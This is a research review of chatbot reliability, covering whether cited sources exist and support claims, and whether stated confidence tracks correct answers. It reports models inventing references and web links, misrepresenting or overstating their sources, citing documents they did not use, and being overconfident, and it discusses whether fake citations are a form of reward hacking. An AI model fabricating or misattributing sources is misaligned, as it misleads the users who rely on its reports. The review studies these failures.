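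The 30% figure has little support. Xing called it a conservative estimate based on the OpenAI paper's analysis of factual uncertainty in training data, but the paper's main text contains no such number. The closest is a hypothetical example in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues would then expect a base model, one without post-training, to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This example is about arbitrary facts and is not an estimate of how often an assistant would have to decline real requests. Many requests aren't for facts. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39% of chatbot users had recently used one for writing or editing and 35% for ideas.

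The actual abstention rate depends on the questions and on the correctness threshold. The rheumatology chatbots declined in 4.2% of exchanges. GPT-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short, difficult factual questions, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper. Instead of refusing outright, a model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or give a vaguer answer, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday.

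Evidence on how users would react is mixed. Li and Aral found, in support of Xing, that coloured highlighting of the AI's certainty lowered trust, even when it marked some passages as highly certain. People in Warren and colleagues' interviews, however, saw a confident error as much worse than one marked as doubtful. One said that after a confident error they "would probably not use AI again". But that was a reaction to an imagined case, and people don't always act as they predict.

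Not all developers have avoided cautious models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on factual questions that it fails to answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%. This shows that a large consumer company was willing to build models that rarely guess in these cases, though not whether users like the behaviour.

The objection about extra computation is strongest against methods that compare several answers. Generating four answers takes about four times as much computation as generating one, and scoring every claim separately adds more steps. Other signals need less. Kumaran and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model assesses its answer before it is asked for a rating. If so, stating that assessment takes only a few extra words. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that a measure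 taken from word probabilities in a single pass separates right answers from wrong ones much better than small models' stated confidence does.

OpenAI adds that recognizing the limits of its knowledge can take a model far less computing than being accurate. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can say so, while one with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answers are to be correct.

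Even an expensive signal can be worth paying for. Suppose an answer costs one cent to generate, and generating three more for comparison catches six errors in every 100 answers. The extra answers cost $3 per 100 questions, or 50 cents for each error caught. That is a small price for catching a wrong dose of medicine, but perhaps too much for catching a mistake about a film.

But the developer pays for the computing, while the user usually suffers the consequences of an error, so a company might leave out a signal worth having. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) makes the related charge that AI makers could do more to limit hallucinations but put speed and scale first. Xing's argument works best as a prediction about what companies will do, and it doesn't show that users would be worse off with a model that admitted doubt.

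### Making models right more often

The main appeal of cutting errors first is that it leaves readers fewer errors to find. Sources and confidence signals leave errors in place and rely on readers to catch them, but readers often don't check. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked twelve students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. For every chatbot, the students hovered over or clicked on references less than a quarter of the time, yet they were mostly very satisfied with the answers.

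Accuracy is also improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads Artificial Analysis's factual test, with 79% of its answers correct. GPT-5.5 led an earlier ranking by the firm with 57%, though the test may have changed in between.

It is harder to say whether better accuracy makes signals less useful. The good flag in the earlier example caught nine of ten errors and wrongly marked 11 of 90 right answers. The table applies that flag to 1,000 answers from each of two invented models.

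| | Model with 10% errors | Model with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 10 |
| Answers flagged | 200 | 130 |
| Errors among the flagged answers | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 110 | 121 |
| Checks per error found, using the flag | 2.2 | 14.4 |
| Checks per error found, at random | 10 | 100 |

Supporters of cutting errors first are right that the flag catches fewer errors with the better model, nine instead of ninety. But finding each error without the flag takes an average of 100 checks with that model, so the flag offers a larger advantage over random checking. People may also stop looking for errors, since Li and Aral found that people who trusted AI search results more spent less time evaluating them. However, 93% of the flag's warnings for the better model are false alarms, up from 55%, so readers might reasonably start ignoring them.

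The calculation assumes that the flag works equally well for both models, but it might not. If better training mainly removes errors that the model was already unsure about, the remaining errors will be ones it makes confidently, like the misconceptions that claim-level scoring failed to catch. A confidence signal would then miss a larger share of errors, and readers would need sources or some other outside check.

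OpenAI points out that accuracy will never reach 100%. A developer can still reduce errors without making the model more knowledgeable. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly, slightly fewer than the older o4-mini's 24%. But it answered only 26% incorrectly, compared with 75% for o4-mini, because it usually declined to answer when o4-mini would have guessed.

A model can learn more facts without a confidence signal, but it needs one to decline the right questions, even if users never see the signal. This complicates the view that errors should be cut first, because reducing errors and developing confidence signals conflict less than they seem to, at least when the model makes fewer errors by declining to answer.

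### The questions of fact

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that researchers can test:

- How often do the sources that chatbots cite exist and support the claims attached to them?
- How well does stated confidence separate right answers from wrong ones, including on unfamiliar questions?
- Can better methods make the signal reliable at a reasonable computing cost, and will it still catch the errors that remain as models improve?
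- How many right answers does a model withhold in order to avoid wrong ones?
- Do people open sources and act on warnings, and do they make better decisions as a result?

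## Whether cited sources exist and support the answer

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, or because it exists but doesn't support the claim. Which failure is more likely depends largely on how the chatbot produced the citation.

### Ways of producing a citation

The simplest way for a model to cite sources is from memory. Without a search tool, it writes a reference the same way it writes everything else, by picking likely words: an author active in the field, a title that sounds right, a plausible journal and year. For a famous paper, the most likely words are usually correct because the reference appears so often in the training text. For an obscure topic, the same process can produce a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

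Most systems that cite outside documents search first and add the citations while writing. Schreieder and colleagues reviewed 126 approaches to citing outside evidence, and 58% retrieved documents before writing. The software numbers the retrieved passages, and the model ends a sentence with a marker such as "[2]", which the software turns into a link. If the software accepts only numbers from its list, each link leads to a document that the search found. A model that writes web addresses itself can still invent them. In both cases the model generates the citation, which doesn't guarantee that the source supports the sentence.

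Software can also look for sources after the model has written its answer, as the German rheumatology chatbots did. Sources found this way exist, and a developer can add a check that removes unsupported claims. But the citation is poor evidence of where the model got the claim, and a search for text resembling a claim tends to find pages that agree with it.

Quotation gives a firmer guarantee because an ordinary program can confirm that the words the model copied appear exactly in the document it was given. A quotation that passes this check is real, but it may still mislead out of context. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, checked excerpts that two automated research systems had taken from web pages and found that 3.8% of one system's excerpts and 6.4% of the other's had lost necessary context.

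Restricting a model to supplied papers helps even without quotation. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a program for drafting scientific articles. The program allows citations only to papers the user provides and makes the model leave a visible gap where those papers offer no support. Without these rules, GPT-5.2 invented 34 of its 135 citations, mostly by attaching made-up authors to the identification number of a real paper. With the rules, GPT-5.2 and a smaller model together produced 168 citations and invented none. The restriction ensures that the papers exist, but the model can still misreport them.

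The remaining method looks for the origin of an answer in the training text. One technique searches the text for long word-for-word matches with the answer. Another estimates how much less likely the answer would have been without a particular document in training. Both need access to the training text, which the largest developers keep private, so users of the main chatbots can't apply them. A match is also little evidence that the answer is true, since the training text contains errors, and many documents may make the same statement.

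### Four tests for a citation

Researchers who measure "citation accuracy" may be asking any of four questions:

- Does the source exist?
- Is it on topic?
- Does it support the claim?
- Did the model use it to write the claim?

Suppose a chatbot describes an imaginary bridge in five statements, with six citations labelled A to F.

| Statement | Citation | Exists | On topic | Supports | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
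| It opened in 1931 | A, the town archive | yes | yes | yes | no |
| It is 412 metres long | B, an engineering report | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| It closed for repairs in 2019 | C, a newspaper article | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 30,000 vehicles cross it each day | D, an invented web address | no | – | no | – |
| (same statement) | E, a traffic survey | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| It carries a tram line | F, a page on another bridge of the same name | yes | no | no | no |

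The newspaper article (C) reports that inspectors *recommended* closing the bridge. The model used the article but misreported it, so a model can use a source that doesn't support its claim. The archive page (A) gives the right year, but the model got the year from training and cited the page without using it. Only B and E pass all four tests.

Citation recall, the share of statements that are fully supported, is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The traffic statement counts as supported because E supports it, even though D is invented. Citation precision, the share of citations that support their statement, is 3 out of 6, or 50%. Deleting D would raise precision to 60% and leave recall unchanged. Deleting the statements about repairs and trams, along with their citations, would raise recall to 100% and precision to 75%, so a chatbot can improve both scores by making fewer claims. Neither score reflects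 the fact that the model didn't use A.

A reader can apply the first three tests by opening the link. Testing for use requires an experiment. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes removing the document and running the model again:

score = P(claim, with the document) − P(claim, without it)

If the model gives the bridge's length correctly 90% of the time with the engineering report and 5% of the time without it, the report scores 0.85. If it gives the opening year correctly 98% of the time with the archive page and 97% without it, the page scores 0.01. A low score doesn't prove that the model ignored the page, because the model might take the year from the page when it's available and recall it from memory when it isn't.

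### How often the sources exist

*GhostCite* reports the largest test of references that models write on request. The researchers asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for lists of publications in 40 fields of computer science. Software searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web, and marked the reference invalid if it found no close match. Of 331,809 references, 50.29% were invalid. Rates ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with GPT-5 at 51%. The researchers manually checked 400 references marked invalid and confirmed that 392 were.

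The rate climbed with the supposed publication date, from 28% of references dated 2000 to 99% of those dated 2025. This is consistent with training text containing few or no recent papers. Some runs had online search switched on, so the figures don't measure memory alone, although search made no consistent difference. The check was also lenient, because the software compared only titles and counted a real title with invented authors as valid.

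Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, also checked details such as the authors, journal and year. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of responses named a paper that the researchers couldn't find. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every detail. When any of the 26 models named a real paper with a working identifier, it almost always got the journal and year right but listed the authors correctly only about half the time. Typically, it gave the correct first author and made up the rest.

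Claude Opus 4.8 invented papers least often, in 10.2% of responses, partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did name a paper, the paper was invented 21.3% of the time.

Models from autumn 2026 do far better on at least one kind of source. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and checked whether the sections they cited from memory exist. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Carbon three of 3,995. Small open-weight models still invented whole laws. These results don't carry over directly to journal articles. A country has a limited number of laws with consecutively numbered sections, so even a wrong section number often matches a real section, while a wrong article title usually matches no real article.

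Asking a language model for sources can lead it to invent them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about case law, medicine and other sciences to twelve open-weight models, some before post-training and some after it. A third of the questions had no correct source. When asked for citations, the post-trained models invented sharply more of them, but most of the others did not. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Naboulsi suspects that training rewards answers that look well sourced, but says the results could be explained equally well by models simply doing what they were asked. Either way, if a model is small and can't search, asking it for sources may lead it to invent more of them.

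Search reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test of eight search chatbots. The testers gave each chatbot excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search could find every article within the first three results. Several chatbots invented links or pointed to copies on other sites, and they generally guessed when they should have declined to answer.

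Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often models invent web addresses. They tested 23,269 addresses from the answers of ten models and research agents from 2024 and 2025. They counted an address as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy to show that the page had once existed. Depending on the model, 3.0% to 13.3% of addresses were invented, and 5% to 18% failed to open, whether invented or not. Rao and colleagues regard the rates of invention as lower bounds, but the archive doesn't hold every page, so some of the "invented" addresses may have been real.

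Overall, "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report, invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for chatbots that search once. Google's agent accounted for almost all of the difference, while OpenAI's invented only 3.5%.

Invented links are also fairly easy to fix, because software can test links automatically. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them correct their answers. Confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because sites block automated visitors. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected.

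### Invented references in courts and journals

The best-known harm from invented sources has occurred in the courts. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which Rao and colleagues cite as an example, a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for filing a brief with cases invented by ChatGPT. The opposing side is likely to discover invented cases because it has every reason to look them up. The number of filings that courts catch therefore measures harm done, but it is a poor measure of how often chatbots invent cases, since lawyers may remove many before filing.

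No opposing side checks the references in academic papers, and invented ones get through. *GhostCite* also examined 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security and found at least one invalid reference in 1.07% of them. The rate averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Language models can't be responsible for all of these, because some date from before ChatGPT and others are human mistakes in a title. One faulty reference appeared in 16 papers, which suggests that authors copy references from one another.

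*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in a computing education conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings. In an earlier audit, Topaz and colleagues flagged thousands of suspected invented references in biomedical papers, including 18 of the 30 references in one surgery paper. Most published papers contain no invented references, but the number of such references is rising in every field where researchers have compared recent years.

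### How often the sources support the claims

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes a 2025 audit by Wu and colleagues, which found that about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported even with web search. Liu and colleagues found a higher share, about half, in 2023, but the questions and methods differed, so the figures don't show a trend.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. Their software paired every sentence with its citations, opened each link and asked a language model whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it. The table shows six of the 14 models.

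| Model | Link works | On topic | Passes fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Twelve of the 14 models gave working links at least 94% of the time, but the share of claims that passed the fact check ranged from 24% to 77%. So a reader who opens a link and finds a page on the right subject still has little evidence that the page supports the claim.

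The method probably makes the citations look worse than they are. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model may not have meant to source. It also compared each sentence with one page at a time, so a sentence that drew on two pages could fail against both. The fact check failed a claim if the page contradicted it, didn't address it or was unclear about it. That is a fair standard for support, but a failed claim isn't necessarily false.

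When models were allowed to search more, their sources supported their claims less often. The share of GPT-5.4's claims that passed the fact check fell from 78.6% with a limit of two searches or page visits to 16.7% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Link validity and topical relevance stayed high throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. Longer searches may also lead to more sentences that combine several pages, which this method handles badly, so the true decline could be smaller.

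Research agents divide the work among several copies of a model, which pass material to one another. One reads pages, another writes notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues checked each step of three open-source systems against the material it had received. Steps that condensed a single document made few mistakes, but in Nvidia's AI-Q, the step that summarized all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences.

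They sorted the mistakes into four types: sentences with no support in the material, sentences based on notes that had already lost their source, sentences with no citation, and sentences that cited only some of the sources they needed. About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports arose at the orchestrator, and roughly two thirds of the orchestrator's errors concerned the citation, not the content. So a sentence that fails a citation audit may well be true and have a source somewhere in the system's notes. Telling the orchestrator to avoid unsourced notes and giving it original excerpts instead of summaries raised citation recall by 5%.

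The newest models have a subtler problem, which is that their conclusions can be stronger than the evidence behind them. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, looked for such conclusions. A report might, for example, cite a paper in which one method wins and conclude that the method is better, although other cited papers found the opposite under different conditions. That sentence is misleading even though each of its citations supports it. The researchers used one program to collect evidence for each conclusion from all the cited documents and a second to look for evidence against it or limits to it. A language model scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

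On one set of research questions, 29% of GPT Luna 5.6's conclusions scored 3 or worse, compared with just over half of Claude Opus 5.5's, 60% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. These rates may be too high, because a human judge agreed with only 62% of a sample of the scores of 3 or worse. The differences between systems are large enough to remain after correcting for this.

One cause is that the models rarely open the pages they cite. Luna opened 19% of them and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on extracts from the search results. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither change worked nearly as well alone. Telling a model to match its claims to the evidence doesn't help much if it hasn't read the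 part of the paper that lists the exceptions.

### Real sources that don't suit the question

A source can support a claim and still be a poor reason to believe it. A personal blog may be fine for a recipe but not for a drug dose. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sent 11,200 real questions from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange to ten models that could search, and evaluated 761,495 citations. A language model classified each source by type. The researchers rated how well that type suited the subject, using a table they had checked with specialists in each field. A separate score measured whether the answer represented the source correctly.

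By these measures, 27.1% of citations came from an unsuitable type of source and 30.6% misrepresented the source. Blogs and social media made up 29.2% of all citations, companies 21.1%, official institutions 17.5% and research publications only 8.8%.

No model did well at both choosing suitable sources and representing them accurately. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources in only 8.0% of citations but distorted the source in 42.3%, while Claude Haiku distorted only 12.3% but chose unsuitable sources in 30.1%. There is little evidence that improving one must harm the other, although Seo and colleagues' term for this pattern, "trade-off", suggests it. Models from the same company behaved similarly, so the ten models amount to roughly five independent cases, and the pattern may just reflect which search engine each company uses. If so, a developer could improve the choice of sources without changing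 the model.

The suitability ratings are also crude because they depend on the type of source and the subject, not the page itself. A blog by a leading cardiologist would fail on a heart question. An official source can also pass when it is wrong, as the outdated rheumatology guideline showed.

Checking each source individually can't show whether the search found a fair selection. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search Shapes Conclusions* that every citation in a report may be correct while the cited documents, as a group, favor one side more than the available evidence does.

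### Whether the model used the source

A citation may pass every test described so far and still not show how the model arrived at its answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (June 2026), van Dort and Heuss looked inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to see what makes it add a citation. They gave it simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" along with one document, and told it to add the marker "[1]" only if it took information from the document.

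The researchers ran each question twice, once with a document that answered it ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an unrelated one. At the end of the answer, they measured how much more likely the model was to write an opening bracket, which starts a citation, than a full stop. Then they copied activations from one run into the other, a few at a time, much as Kumaran and colleagues did with confidence. If copying an activation changed this difference, that activation helped determine whether the model added a citation.

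Swapping the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The question was the same in both runs, but this activation differed depending on whether the document had already mentioned Uganda. The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive, though it should have been if the model had cited the document because it took its answer from there.

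Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on the rule of thumb of citing a document if it mentions the same name as the question. They also found that strengthening the parts of the network involved in this behaviour by 20% restored more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly omitted, with a negligible effect on whether its answers were right.

Matching names often indicate relevance, so the rule can produce correct citations. But it also makes the marker weak evidence of where the answer came from. The model could know the capital of Uganda from training, notice that the document mentions Uganda, and cite it. The experiment doesn't prove this happened, because the researchers traced how the model decides to cite, not how it finds the answer. It also covers only one small model and questions with one-word answers. Larger models, or models trained specifically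 to cite, may work differently.

A behavioural experiment on another small model supports the same conclusion. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B answer questions from five passages with one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from an answer into a passage that the model had not cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the Ledger article was still available.

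The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the four words, it essentially never moved. Khan and Bhuyan take this to mean that about one in seven Wikipedia-based citations is unfaithful. A more cautious reading is that matching words can move this share of citations. Real documents rarely contain a copy of the model's own sentence, and those that do partly support it.

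Models also sometimes use a source without citing it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, together with the search results behind the answers. A noticeable share of claims matched pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited, so readers had no link to check.

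Training a model to give better answers doesn't necessarily make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan repeated their test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. The trained agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's. The experiment could have missed a difference smaller than about seven percentage points, but it rules out a large improvement. A developer who wants citations to show where an answer came from would probably have to reward that directly.

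## How far stated confidence tracks correct answers

If a citation doesn't show where an answer came from, a reader might ask the model how sure it is. Early research on this was encouraging, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* summarizes three of the results. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that models could sometimes judge whether their own answers were true, and Lin and colleagues showed that a model could learn to express calibrated uncertainty in words. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that asking an assistant for its confidence could work better than using the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answer.

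According to *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), another 2023 study, by Xiong and colleagues, found that stated confidence was often too high, although calibration tended to improve as models became more capable. Later studies mostly agree that stated confidence carries some information and runs too high. They disagree on how much, partly because researchers ask models for it in different ways.

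### How researchers ask

Researchers usually ask a model to state its confidence in the same prompt as the question. For example, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100. Their prompt explained that 100 meant certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options.

The rating scale affects how closely stated confidence tracks correct answers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 100 but used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of the total. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers at exactly 100, and 79% of those were correct. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and 85% of the answers it rated 95 were correct.

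A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better. Dai and Wang scored how much of the available information about correctness the ratings conveyed, with 1 meaning all of it. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale from 60 to 100 lowered GPT-5.2's score to 0.69, because its ratings stayed crowded near the top. Relabelling the original ratings couldn't have produced these changes, because the score measures how well the ratings separate correct answers from wrong ones.

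Researchers can also give models phrases instead of numbers to rate their confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a range of probabilities. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), how closely a model's ratings agree between two formats depends partly on the model, and larger models such as Claude and GPT are more consistent.

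*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compares four sources of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Word probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, stated phrases and stated numbers. Calibration was better in English than in the other languages.

That order doesn't always hold. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated than word probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The models reasoned in writing before they answered, which distorts word probabilities. Once a model has written "the answer should be C", it is almost certain to give C as its final answer, so C gets a high probability whether or not it is correct.

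*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that models' stated confidence and their word probabilities were about equally well calibrated in English. In African languages, stated confidence was worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.561 against 0.429 for word probabilities. The two measures used different prompts, and models chose the same option under both on only 73% of the African-language questions, so asking for confidence may also change the answer. The calibration gap remained on the questions where the answers matched.

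The timing of a confidence rating also matters. A rating given before the attempt is a forecast that can help someone decide whether to use the model at all, while one given afterwards judges a particular answer, which the model may favour because it is its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested this by presenting an answer either as the model's own or as part of the user's question, and found that models were overconfident in their own answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) collected ratings in a separate request after the answer and found that they tracked commitment more than correctness.

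Most studies ask for one rating per answer, but Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option, which also shows how close the second choice came. They point out that researchers could instead ask a model to estimate its score on a whole test and say how certain it is of that estimate. A student who is convinced she failed an exam she passed has both underestimated herself and been too certain. Ratings of single answers can't separate those two errors.

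Small wording changes seem to matter less. *Look It Up* (2025) tried two phrasings of the request on 100 questions with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and the ratings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. This suggests the answers rank similarly under both phrasings, although one phrasing could still produce higher ratings throughout and so change the calibration.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models the same 200 multiple-choice questions three times. The questions, which the researchers keep private, cover spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known texts and facts that a model can't know. One of the last group asks for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. A human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

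The main measure was the Brier score, which the researchers compared with a baseline of 0.1875. This is the average score of someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence every time, since a quarter of the guesses are right and score 0.75² (0.5625), while the rest are wrong and score 0.25² (0.0625).

The table shows seven of the models and the volunteer. The "constant confidence" column, added for comparison, gives the Brier score each would have received by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. This score equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

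| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
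| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasize that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. On the Brier score this rests on a near tie, since Claude Opus 4.6 came first only before rounding. The comparison with constant confidence supports their point better. Constant confidence has no discrimination, so a model that beats it must be giving some information about which answers are right. Opus 4.6 beat it by 0.079 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 0.040.

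Five of the 15 models, the last four in the table and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored worse than the baseline. The baseline is a harsh standard, so a model can miss it and still give useful confidence ratings. A random guesser is wrong three times out of four, and when it is, a rating of 25% is only 25 points off. A model that is right two thirds of the time is harder to predict, and would score about 0.22 even if it always stated exactly that accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 missed the baseline, but its ratings were more informative than constant confidence would have been. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than both the baseline and constant confidence. Its accuracy hardly changed with its stated confidence, so it had poor discrimination as well as poor calibration.

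The choice of questions probably made discrimination easier than it would be in ordinary use. A model can score well partly by giving low confidence to questions about kiosks and high confidence to arithmetic, which doesn't show whether it can pick out the one wrong date in a history answer. The better models often gave 25% confidence on the unknowable questions but were right more often than that, so they were underconfident there.

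Within each generation, a company's larger model had a better (lower) Brier score than its smaller one. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high. Newer models weren't always better, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models.

### The hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%, but this nine-point gap averages overconfidence in some cases with underconfidence in others. On science trivia, ten of the eleven models were underconfident. On logic problems from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with an average confidence of 86%, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was right 97% of the time with an average confidence of 82%.

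Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It appears when confidence changes less than accuracy does, as in this invented example:

| Questions | Right answers | Average confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30% | 55% | +25 points |
| Medium | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Easy | 100% | 90% | −10 points |

On a test with 60 hard questions and 40 easy ones, this model would get 58% right with an average confidence of 69%, making it overconfident by 11 points. On a test with 20 hard questions and 80 easy ones, the same model would get 86% right with an average confidence of 83%, making it underconfident by 3 points. The nine-point gap that Michael and colleagues found therefore depends partly on their mix of questions. Lowering every rating by nine points would improve calibration on harder tests and worsen it on easier ones.

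Choosing questions *because* a model failed them has an even larger effect. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence on 100 questions and gets 80 right, it will be 80% confident and always wrong on a test made up of only the 20 it missed.

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) used a milder form of this selection. Experts submitted over 70,000 questions, and only the 13,000 that several leading models answered incorrectly went to human review. On the August 2025 leaderboard, calibration errors ranged from 34 to 89 points. The selection probably inflated these figures, most of all for the models used to filter the questions. But it can't explain all of the differences between models, since two with similar accuracy, 21.6% and 20.3%, had calibration errors of 72 and 34 points.

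Michael and colleagues designed a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without selecting questions by their results. In one example, a model estimates the age at which a 25-year-old American man will die, and how likely that estimate is to be within five years of the truth. The researchers calculated the correct probability from official life tables. They could make the question harder by narrowing the margin without changing anything else.

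| Margin | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

So the hard-easy effect is not just a product of how researchers choose questions. Michael and colleagues consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation, and it requires no bias towards boasting. Any noisy estimate tends to be too high when the true value is low and too low when it is high. If the true chance of a correct answer is 10%, a confidence rating can be too low by at most 10 points but too high by as much as 90.

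Models trained to reason before answering adjusted their confidence much better. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probabilities, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Memory may explain some of this, since about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of familiarity with the life tables. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such signs in only one of its 751 replies and still had a low ECE of 0.040. Reasoning models can therefore do well without reciting the tables, although predicting lifespans from population statistics is an unusual task.

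### High confidence in almost every answer

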